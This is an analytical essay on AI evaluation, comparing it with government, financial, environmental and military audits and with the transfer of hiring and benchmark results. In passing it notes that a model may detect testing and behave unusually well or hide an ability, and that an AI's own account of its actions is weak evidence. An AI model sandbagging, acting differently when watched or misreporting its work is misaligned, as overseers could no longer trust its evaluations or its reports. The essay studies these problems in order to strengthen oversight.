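### Grading independence on three scales

Auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI, which creates a dependence that financial disclosures won't reveal. An auditor with no financial ties to a developer may still use that developer's model to look for faults, and the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

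The first scale measures control. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, a separate organization paid by the company gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access rights, gets 3.

The second is about shared technology, such as the model family, the software tools and the safety filters. An AI auditor built on the same model gets 0. A person who repeats an important check by hand gets 3, because that check doesn't rely on the same technology.

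The third is about evidence. An AI system's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs get 1 if the system can't alter them but its provider can. A record gets 2 if nobody can change it later without being noticed, and 3 if the provider could not have fabricated it.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a developer pays an outside firm whose staff repeat every important check by hand but rely on the developer's ordinary logs, the grades are 2, 3 and 1, so the audit gets 1. This rule stops a developer from making up for doubtful logs by hiring a famous firm. But it would give the same overall grade to an audit by the developer's own second team, so readers should see all three grades.

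The second scale rests on some simple mathematics. Let p₁ be the chance that the system under audit misses a fault, p₂ the chance that its auditor does, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If an evaluator and its auditor each miss 20 percent of faults independently, both will miss 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12 percent. With a correlation of 1, both will miss 20 percent, and the auditor catches nothing the evaluator missed. As with panels of AI judges, adding more auditors that use the same model won't solve the problem of correlated misses.

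Different technology doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, so the 4 percent figure is optimistic.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This estimate depends on the assumptions that 90 percent of the AI auditor's misses come from causes it shares with the system, and that the internal team would report a problem 60 percent of the time.

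A tamper-proof record may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases it had stopped at exactly its size limit. Each important record should therefore state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

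### Who can run the test

Some evaluators have no ties to the developer but still depend on others for computers, money or access to models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) give auditors four things to examine: who has power over the evaluation, on what terms evaluators get access to resources, whether those resources are adequate, and how much independence results. They distinguish two kinds of power: deciding what to test and how, and controlling the models, computers, data and funding.

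Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to the joint exercise of July 2025, but there is no record that it ran a model. Its staff wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, contributed to the analysis and co-authored the report. Singapore and the UK led the main testing, and in all three joint exercises the institutes that led also ran the models. The US and UK found Singapore's scoring error in 2024 because they had run the same test themselves. An institute that only supplies questions can't catch errors this way.

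Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources had partial independence at most. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. They also treat a charity's grant as money the evaluator controls, but a company's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. That distinction is sensible when the company can withdraw the credits, but an evaluator who needs another grant next year may also feel pressure from the charity. The study is better evidence about what kind of help evaluators need than about how common dependence is. For example, an institute that already writes good tasks needs secure access to models more than another invitation to contribute.

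### A few trusted auditors or many protected researchers

People who want better outside scrutiny of AI disagree about who should provide it. Some favor giving a small number of vetted auditors deep access, while others favor legal protection for many outside researchers, who would test models without an invitation.

The main argument for deep access is that without it, outsiders can't examine a model before its release or one that only employees use, or compare a company's written policy with what its staff do. Much of the information they would need is also too sensitive to publish, because it could help someone steal a model or attack its users.

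Deep access is expensive, and each person who receives it could leak something. Companies can reduce the risk by using monitored computers or having auditors work on site. They may eventually use secure computing setups that hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the company, but Anthropic and AISI have tried one of these only on small systems that were not in use. A harder problem is that few people are qualified, and many experts own shares in AI companies. A small group of auditors could all miss the same things, and they would depend on the companies for future access.

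Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models uninvited risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal "safe harbour", a guarantee that nobody will punish good-faith research. Protected researchers could take part without being chosen by a company, and could test languages and uses that a small team would never consider. Having many researchers also helps. If 200 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 87 percent. But outside researchers have no chance of finding a flaw in a model that only employees can use.

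Legal protection for researchers also has drawbacks. Someone preparing an attack could claim to be doing research, and an honest researcher could publish a dangerous method before the company has fixed the problem. Companies would also have to sort through many reports, some of them wrong. Legal protection doesn't pay for computing power, so researchers with little money might gain few practical opportunities from it.

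Deep access should have priority when deciding whether to release a model, because public testing starts too late to inform that decision. Once a model is in use, legal protection is a cheaper way to get many different people looking for problems. Brundage and colleagues support both, but would protect only researchers who follow established good practice. That protection is worth less if the developer judges who has complied, because an uninvited researcher then needs the developer's goodwill almost as much as an invited auditor does. A regulator could instead publish the conditions in advance, such as leaving customers' data alone and giving the company a fixed time to repair a flaw before anyone discloses it.

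## Who checks the auditors, and whether it works

An auditor with enough money, access and qualified staff can still do poor work, so several professions have someone who checks the auditors. These reviewers mostly look at whether the auditors followed proper procedures. They can do that without ground truth, but auditors who followed procedures may still have reached the wrong conclusions.

### Peer review of government auditors

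GAO, which audited the Army's readiness ratings, must follow US government auditing standards, which require an outside review at least every three years. The latest review GAO had published by November 2025 covers its work in 2022. A team from the national audit offices of Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden gave GAO a pass, the highest rating (GAO, *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices*). The team finished in September 2023 (GAO, *Peer Review*).

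GAO's *2023 Peer Review* (2023) says the team had to determine whether GAO had designed its quality control system suitably and whether its staff had complied with it. Reviewers interview staff and managers, read documents and test a sample of audits, according to an interview on Federal News Network. They could discover that GAO had published a figure without checking it. They would be less likely to object that seven battalions chosen by judgement can't represent the whole Army, because GAO had disclosed how it chose them. GAO also writes the auditing standards, so a weakness in them could remain after every review.

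GAO's *External Peer Review*, part of the standards, tells reviewers to examine a cross section of audits and to consider "peer review risk", which includes the risk that they overlook significant weaknesses. An audit office could measure some of that risk by adding a file with known faults to the sample.

National audit offices arrange these reviews among themselves, and GAO agreed the terms of its own review with Norway's office. The reviewers don't depend on GAO for money, but they may one day need a foreign office to review them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. GAO's inspector general changes reviewers. GAO OIG's *Peer Review Reports* lists the inspector general of the National Credit Union Administration as the reviewer in 2018 and that of the Architect of the Capitol in 2021. Changing reviewers makes it harder to trade favours, but people with the same training can still overlook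 the same mistakes.

### Public inspection of financial auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect financial auditors. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms every three years. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows how often they found such audits at the four largest firms, the Big Four. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the last comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

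| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with a deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The Big Four's deficiency rates in PCAOB inspections have recently fallen so steeply that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) questions what the decline means. Ernst & Young's rate, for example, fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025. The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient or picked easier audits.

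The choice of audits alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose that 10 percent of a firm's audits are risky, and that 40 percent of those are deficient, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Inspectors who take half their sample from the risky group will find a deficiency rate of 22.5 percent. If they choose at random the following year, they will find about 8.5 percent, even though no audit has improved. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* describes the PCAOB's sample as "non-statistical", so its deficiency rates don't estimate the rate for all audits.

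The same regulator still found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the idea that inspectors had stopped inspecting carefully, because the firms and audits were different. A better test would be to have inspectors regrade Big Four files from 2023 and 2025 with names and dates removed.

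Comparisons between inspected and uninspected auditors are better evidence that inspection works. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. These differences did not exist before inspections began. Governments decided whether to admit the inspectors, so this was not a randomized experiment, but it suggests that the possibility of inspection makes auditors more willing to give bad news. Investors also reacted more strongly to companies' earnings reports after US inspections began. This shows that they trusted the figures more, though the figures may not have improved.

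#### A regulator under pressure

The PCAOB recently survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board cut its 2026 budget to $362.1 million and planned to shrink its staff. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the consent of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

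Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to confirm that the system works. A fault in the system can affect hundreds of audits, so checking it could reveal more problems than reviewing a handful of files. But a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and not follow them. Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to help find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). A firm that overlooks a risk could then lead inspectors to miss it too. Logothetis has promised to keep some ordinary file reviews and make the choice of files unpredictable. If inspectors chose some of those files at random, the regulator could also measure whether audits were improving.

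The public may learn less from the new approach. By law, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its inspection report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but investors can't see which problems were fixed. Logothetis says that the regulator doesn't intend to make its reports less transparent.

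A new quality control standard for audit firms takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the SEC gave final approval in early November (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The original version would have required the largest firms to appoint an outside reviewer for their quality control. The PCAOB (2026) dropped that requirement in September, among changes meant to cut costs and bring the standard closer to others. This removes one outside check as inspectors prepare to rely more on the firms' own systems.

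### Accreditation, and the new standard for AI certifiers

Laboratories and certifiers answer to accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK. Assessors from these bodies examine a certifier's procedures and staff records and watch some of its audits. They also look at laboratories' results on samples with known answers, although laboratories tend to do better when they know a sample is a test. This chain also ends in mutual review, with accreditation bodies evaluating one another under international agreements.

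ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025, extends the system to AI. It sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (a company's policies and procedures for handling the risks of its AI) under ISO/IEC 42001. Its additions to the general rules for certifiers include what auditors must know about AI and how to work out the length of an audit. The general rules already require impartiality, so a certifier can't advise a client on building the system it will certify.

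This kind of certificate covers a company's procedures, not its models. A company could have a sound procedure for reviewing test results and still use a hacking test that is too easy. The company may also choose and pay its certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard's impartiality rules address who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor and the company use the same AI technology or whether the company could have altered the evidence.

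In a September 2025 roadmap, the British government judged that the field was not ready for it to accredit companies that check AI. It planned to start with individual practitioners instead, through a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. In its 2026 toolkit for AI in the public sector, the government tells teams to use testers who are independent of the project but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, does not specify how independent they must be.

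The EU's AI Act relies on "notified bodies", private or public organisations that national authorities approve to check products before sale. Companies can assess most high-risk uses of AI themselves, but need a notified body for some biometric systems and for products that already require one, such as many medical devices. Under the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should use qualified outside evaluators, but the code did not set up a scheme to accredit those evaluators.

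### A certifier that followed the rules

Notified bodies have checked medical devices in the EU since the 1990s, and one of them, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, missed a fraud that lasted for years. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, around 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants.

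The certifier never examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed the fraud without anyone cutting open an implant. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each needs 300 grams of gel, for a total of 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only ten tonnes of the approved gel, an auditor should ask what the other implants contain. Someone auditing an AI developer could likewise compare its computing bills with the test runs it disclosed.

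In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland had therefore not necessarily broken the rules by skipping these checks. German authorities had approved it as a certifier, but this extra layer of oversight didn't help. Later EU law requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least every five years. That fixes one weakness in the method, but the manufacturer still pays the certifier.

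### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large randomized trial of whether it helps to change who chooses and pays the auditor. The trial involved environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. The auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

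These safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, would cost around 40,000. Many auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

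- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Half of these backchecks took place within ten days of the audit.
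- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked factories under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The results for airborne particles show what the auditors had been doing:

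| Particle readings | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules: at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 39% | 14% |

A cluster of readings just below a limit suggests cheating but doesn't prove it, because factories might really aim to stay just within the law. The backchecks ruled out that explanation. An auditor of readiness reports could look for a similar cluster of units that barely qualify for the top personnel rating, then count the soldiers in some of them.

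Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues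 cap the top 1 percent of readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

#### Which part worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the backchecks, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. A government that copied only the random assignment might get much less benefit, since a badly paid auditor could still invent the readings. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped at that point. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

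Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, a set fee and rechecking by academic auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The evidence for each reform is weaker than the evidence from the original experiment, because a permanent scheme gives factories and auditors more time to find ways around the rules.

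The same approach would suit many parts of a readiness or AI audit. A central office could pay evaluators from its own budget, assign them to battalions at random, and send a second team to recount a fifth of the vehicles. A regulator could collect a fee from every AI developer and use it to pay auditors whom the developers did not choose. But qualified AI auditors are so few that random assignment might send people to test something they don't understand. The regulator should therefore draw only from those with the right expertise.

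### Where does the chain end?

The engineering colleges could have cheated too, but hiring someone to check them would have raised the same question about the new checkers. The checking could reasonably stop with the colleges because they had little reason to lie. They never audited these factories for money, and the factories could not dismiss them.

Each extra layer of checking also helps less than the one before, for the same reason that each extra AI judge does. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, if a shared cause such as a bad textbook makes every reviewer miss the same 5 percent of faults, and each independently misses 20 percent of the rest, one reviewer misses 24 percent of faults, two together miss 8.8 percent, and three miss 5.8 percent. Adding more such reviewers never brings the figure below 5 percent, so after the second or third it's better to look for someone who works differently.

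Random backchecks can keep auditors honest without checking everything they do. If an auditor gains g from a false report, and a backcheck exposes it with probability q and costs the auditor L, lying doesn't pay on average as long as

q × L > g

With a 20 percent chance of exposure, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter a false report. If nobody can recognise a false report, that chance is zero and no penalty is large enough. A second team can expose an auditor who invented the number of working tanks, but not one who privately doubts that a battalion would fight well and reports the opposite.

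In a 2012 paper, the economist David Rahman proposed a way to check a monitor without a second one. The person in charge secretly changes something and rewards the monitor for reporting it. This is the same idea as a planted case, and it too is limited to things that someone can arrange in advance.

#### Four other answers

*Rotation and mutual review* stop auditors from becoming too close to one client. They don't need ground truth, but they are weak on their own. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reporting, because the next auditor also depended on the factory for payment. Mutual review can find a missing document or a broken rule, but it is unlikely to find a mistake that the whole profession makes.

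*Published evidence* lets the chain of auditors end with anyone willing to check. If GAO publishes its data and calculations, a critic can repeat the calculations without trusting GAO or its Norwegian reviewers. Critics can also challenge the reasoning, which is valuable when nobody can observe the truth. But readiness data are often classified, and some AI test results would help an attacker. Even where publication is safe, it achieves little if nobody has the time or skill to check the evidence.

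*Liability* gives an auditor something to lose, but a court has to establish what went wrong. That was hard even in the PIP case, where the victims were known and laboratories could test the implants. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. If a battalion never goes to war, nobody will suffer from an inflated rating or be able to sue over it. A court could still punish an auditor for falsely claiming to have run a test, because that claim is about the audit rather than how the battalion would perform in war.

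*Answerability to a legislature* is useful when the evidence has to stay secret. Legislators can see classified reports, call witnesses and protect an auditor from the department it audits. But they can't predict how a future war will go any better than the auditor can, and they have interests of their own. For example, the attempt to abolish the PCAOB came from Congress, which oversees it.

Publication is the best of these answers when ground truth is missing, because it doesn't depend on finding a final checker everybody trusts. Where secrecy prevents it, a legislature can appoint rival teams to examine the full evidence and publish where they disagree. The teams can settle what the evaluators did and whether the scores follow from it, but they can't confirm that a battalion that wins exercises will win a war, or that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. On those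 questions, both teams should publish their reasons and state in advance which observations would show they were wrong.

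## Deciding how far a finding transfers

An auditor can't validate every method from scratch, so much of the evidence has to come from other settings. An army might adopt a rating scheme that another army has already checked, assuming it will work as well in the new setting. Someone auditing AI evaluators might copy the rules that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. That is a bigger step, because the lesson has to hold in a different field.

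### Hiring tests in different workplaces

Psychologists who study hiring have argued for almost 50 years about whether a test that works for one employer will work for another. They express a test's validity as the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. Studies of the same kind of test used to give very different results, so most of these psychologists believed that validity depended on the workplace and that each employer needed its own study.

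In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter began to argue that much of this variation was a statistical artefact, caused mainly by small samples. The US Employment Service ran 515 early studies of its ability test, with an average of 75 people in each and an average correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation had been 0.25 everywhere, about 95 percent of studies of that size would have found correlations anywhere from 0.04 to 0.46. An employer with a result at the low end would have thought the test nearly useless, and one at the high end would have thought it excellent, although it worked equally well for both. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award*, such findings led the field to reject the belief that validity depends on the situation.

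Two other problems make a test look worse than it is. Supervisors' ratings contain errors, which weaken the correlation. Employers also have performance ratings only for the people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, the remaining scores are similar, and it is hard to see whether higher scores go with better work. Psychologists call this range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter corrected for both problems in their 1998 summary. For cognitive ability tests, correcting for rating errors raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

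In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had often made the second correction much too large. In about 80 percent of the studies, the people tested already had the job. Their employers had chosen them by some other method, such as an interview, so their test scores would be unusually similar only if that method had picked nearly the same people as the test would have. If the two methods correlate at 0.5 or less and the employer hires more than one applicant in ten, the spread of test scores shrinks by at most 10 percent. Hunter's correction for cognitive tests implied that it had shrunk by a third.

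Sackett and colleagues left out corrections they could not justify and combined the results with other data. The table's last column shows the range that should contain the true validity in 80 percent of settings.

| | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Structured interviews (the same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |

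The figures were inflated because researchers carelessly applied a finding from some studies to others. For interviews, they measured the range restriction in 14 of 245 studies and applied the average to all of them, without knowing whether the other studies had selected people in the same way.

#### The replies

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. It reports that employees' scores on cognitive tests typically have about 70 percent of the spread of applicants' scores. If so, the simplest standard correction would raise a correlation of 0.31 to about 0.42. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that it supports correction when the necessary data exist, but that most studies don't say how the employees were originally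 hired.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) add in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the new ranking of hiring methods is unfair because it compares some corrected figures with uncorrected ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, and the matter is unsettled. The critics are probably right that 0.31 is somewhat too low for the old studies. But the case for 0.51 is weaker, because Hunter estimated the spread of applicants' scores by pooling people who already had jobs.

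Both figures may be out of date for hiring. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimates a validity of 0.22. The same argument about corrections applies to that estimate, but the uncorrected correlation was also low, at 0.16. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found a similar decline and attributed it to rising education. Employers who require a degree have already filtered applicants by ability, so the people who take the test differ less in ability. A method can therefore lose validity over decades even if the test stays the same.

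#### What an auditor can take from this

Suppose readiness ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with results at a combat training center among 20 battalions in one division, and 0.2 among 20 battalions in another. Even if the ratings worked equally well in both divisions, a gap at least that large would appear about 31 percent of the time. The auditor should collect more cases before trying to explain why the ratings work better in the first division. If the Army sends mostly highly rated battalions to the centers, both correlations will also be too low, but correcting them requires knowing the ratings of the battalions that stayed at home.

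How much a method's validity varies across settings matters as much as its average. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares structured interviews with one kind of questionnaire about applicants' past experience. The interviews have the higher average validity, 0.42 against 0.38, but the bottom of their range is 0.18, against 0.26 for the questionnaires. A cautious employer might therefore prefer the questionnaire. An army that can't test a borrowed rating scheme should likewise check how well the scheme worked in the settings where it did worst.

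### What has to stay the same

An average across many settings doesn't help if none of them resembles the new one. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a result from one setting can be used to calculate the result in another, a property they call transportability. They point out that researchers usually list reasons why a finding might not transfer but rarely state the assumptions under which it would.

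In their example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

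Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The star marks New York, and Σ means a sum over all age groups.

The same calculation works for a test with several kinds of task. Suppose that a coding benchmark consists mostly of bug fixes, while a company mostly needs new features:

| | Agent's success rate | Share of the benchmark | Share of the company's work |
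|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| New features | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | | 80% | 55% |

New features make up 20 percent of the tasks in the benchmark and 70 percent of the tasks at the company. In the test, the agent completes 40 percent of the new features and 90 percent of the other tasks, so it scores 80 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40). Weighting the same success rates by the company's mix of tasks predicts a score of 55 percent there (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40). This prediction holds only if the agent does as well on each kind of task at the company as it did in the test. If the company's code is badly documented and the agent completes only 20 percent of the new features, the true figure will be 41 percent (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20).

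The benchmark can't show whether the agent's 40 percent completion rate carries over to the company's own work, but the auditor could check by giving the agent 40 of the company's new-feature tasks. If the rate carried over, the agent would complete about 16, and the chance of its completing eight or fewer would be less than 1 percent.

#### When reweighting makes things worse

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers didn't record age, but did record language skills, which tend to improve with age. New Yorkers have better language skills. If that is because they are older, the researchers need to adjust the Los Angeles result before applying it to New York. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the result already applies, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. The recorded data look the same in both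 cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

An auditor who reweights a benchmark's results to match the length of a company's tasks could predict failures that don't happen. The benchmark's long tasks may be hard for an AI agent because they have many steps, while the company's tasks may take a long time because employees wait for approvals.

Even a sensible adjustment for differences between sites often isn't enough. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies from 65 sites, in which laboratories had repeated the same social science experiments. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for participant characteristics such as age, gender, education and politics. The actual results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. On a common scale, the differences that the adjustment missed were usually smaller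 than those it covered. Researchers can use this pattern to decide how much to widen their predicted ranges.

That remedy applies to sites that differ by accident, as laboratories do when they try to run the same experiment. An enemy, however, looks for the difference that does the most damage. If a battalion succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks by day and 40 percent at night, an average weighted by the hours of daylight overstates how well it would do against an opponent who attacks at night, so the auditor should report the night figure separately. Likewise, if a model is good at helping with only one kind of cyber attack, the auditor should report that result separately, because an attacker can choose that kind.

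The system being tested can also change the mix of tasks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what people ask a chatbot depends partly on its earlier answers and on the design of the product. Users may also give a better model harder work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a score weighted by actual use alongside the usual average, but an auditor would need to update the weights regularly.

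#### Findings that never meet

Sometimes people combine two sound studies that are about different things. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a model that does well on legal questions and a separate study of lawyers reviewing an AI product's drafts. Both might involve "legal reasoning", but the first result doesn't support the second if the model, the questions or the measure of success differ. Reynolds proposes comparing the object, population, conditions, outcome and period at each step of an argument. In one real case, companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of invented information. Researchers later found such errors in more than 17 percent of queries.

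Results from AI tests often transfer only partly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks for AI agents in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the low end, an agent's rank on one benchmark is a weak guide to its rank on another. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), which studies how the choice of evaluator affects rankings, reports that its own results transferred less well as conditions became less familiar, with a correlation of 0.76 when only the test procedure changed and 0.62 on other platforms.

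### Battalions and AI models compared

Pearl and Bareinboim's advice to name the differences first is also useful for comparing whole fields, although no formula can do the rest.

| Feature | Military unit | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | People leave and skills fade gradually | The developer replaces one version with another |
| Cost of repeating a test | Days of work for hundreds or thousands of people | Mostly computing time |
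| Main incentive | The commander's career | The company's sales and release dates |
| Awareness of the test | Soldiers know they are in an exercise | A model may guess, rightly or wrongly |

A military commander has a career incentive to want a high score, while an AI developer usually has a commercial incentive to want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. An auditor with military experience will look for exercises that were too easy. They should do the same with a coding benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test they should look for weak elicitation.

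Awareness of being tested can also affect soldiers and models differently. Sackett and colleagues describe US Army research in the 1980s in which observers with checklists watched soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio. They expect that most soldiers gave their best effort while being watched, so the results showed what soldiers could do, not what they usually did. An auditor can treat a unit's good result in an exercise as close to the best it can do under those conditions. A model's result is harder to interpret because evaluation awareness could lead it to behave unusually well or to hide an ability.

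#### How many tests are enough

Sample sizes don't carry over between the fields, or even between two claims about the same model. Seven battalions were enough for GAO to find serious weaknesses in 1991 because the failures were common and obvious. Rare failures need far more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many harmless results an evaluator needs to distinguish a model that causes harm at rate p from one that causes it half as often. To make the safer possibility ten times as likely as before, relative to the other, the number of tests is roughly

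n = 4.6 ÷ p

That is about 460 tests if p is 1 percent, and about 46,000 if p is one in 10,000. An AI developer may be able to run that many, provided the runs are close to independent, but no army could hold 46,000 exercises. An army has to learn more from each exercise, by having observers record how a unit failed as well as whether it did.

The number of separate things tested also differs. Testing 20 battalions shows how much battalions vary, whereas running one model 20,000 times shows only how much that model's output varies, not how the next model will behave.

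#### How long a rating stays valid

A battalion's rating goes out of date gradually. In 1991, the Army allowed up to 18 months between formal evaluations. If 3 percent of a battalion's people left each month, only 58 percent of those evaluated would still be there after 18 months. Losing a few key people can matter more than losing many others. A readiness rating should therefore have an expiry date, and lapse sooner if the unit loses a set share of its leaders or receives a major new weapon.

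A stored AI model doesn't change, so a record of what it did under certain settings stays accurate, but a claim about what people can do with it may become outdated. Attackers may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools, so the same model could be safely below a threshold in January and above it in June. If the developer releases a new version, the old rating doesn't cover it, even if the product keeps the same name.

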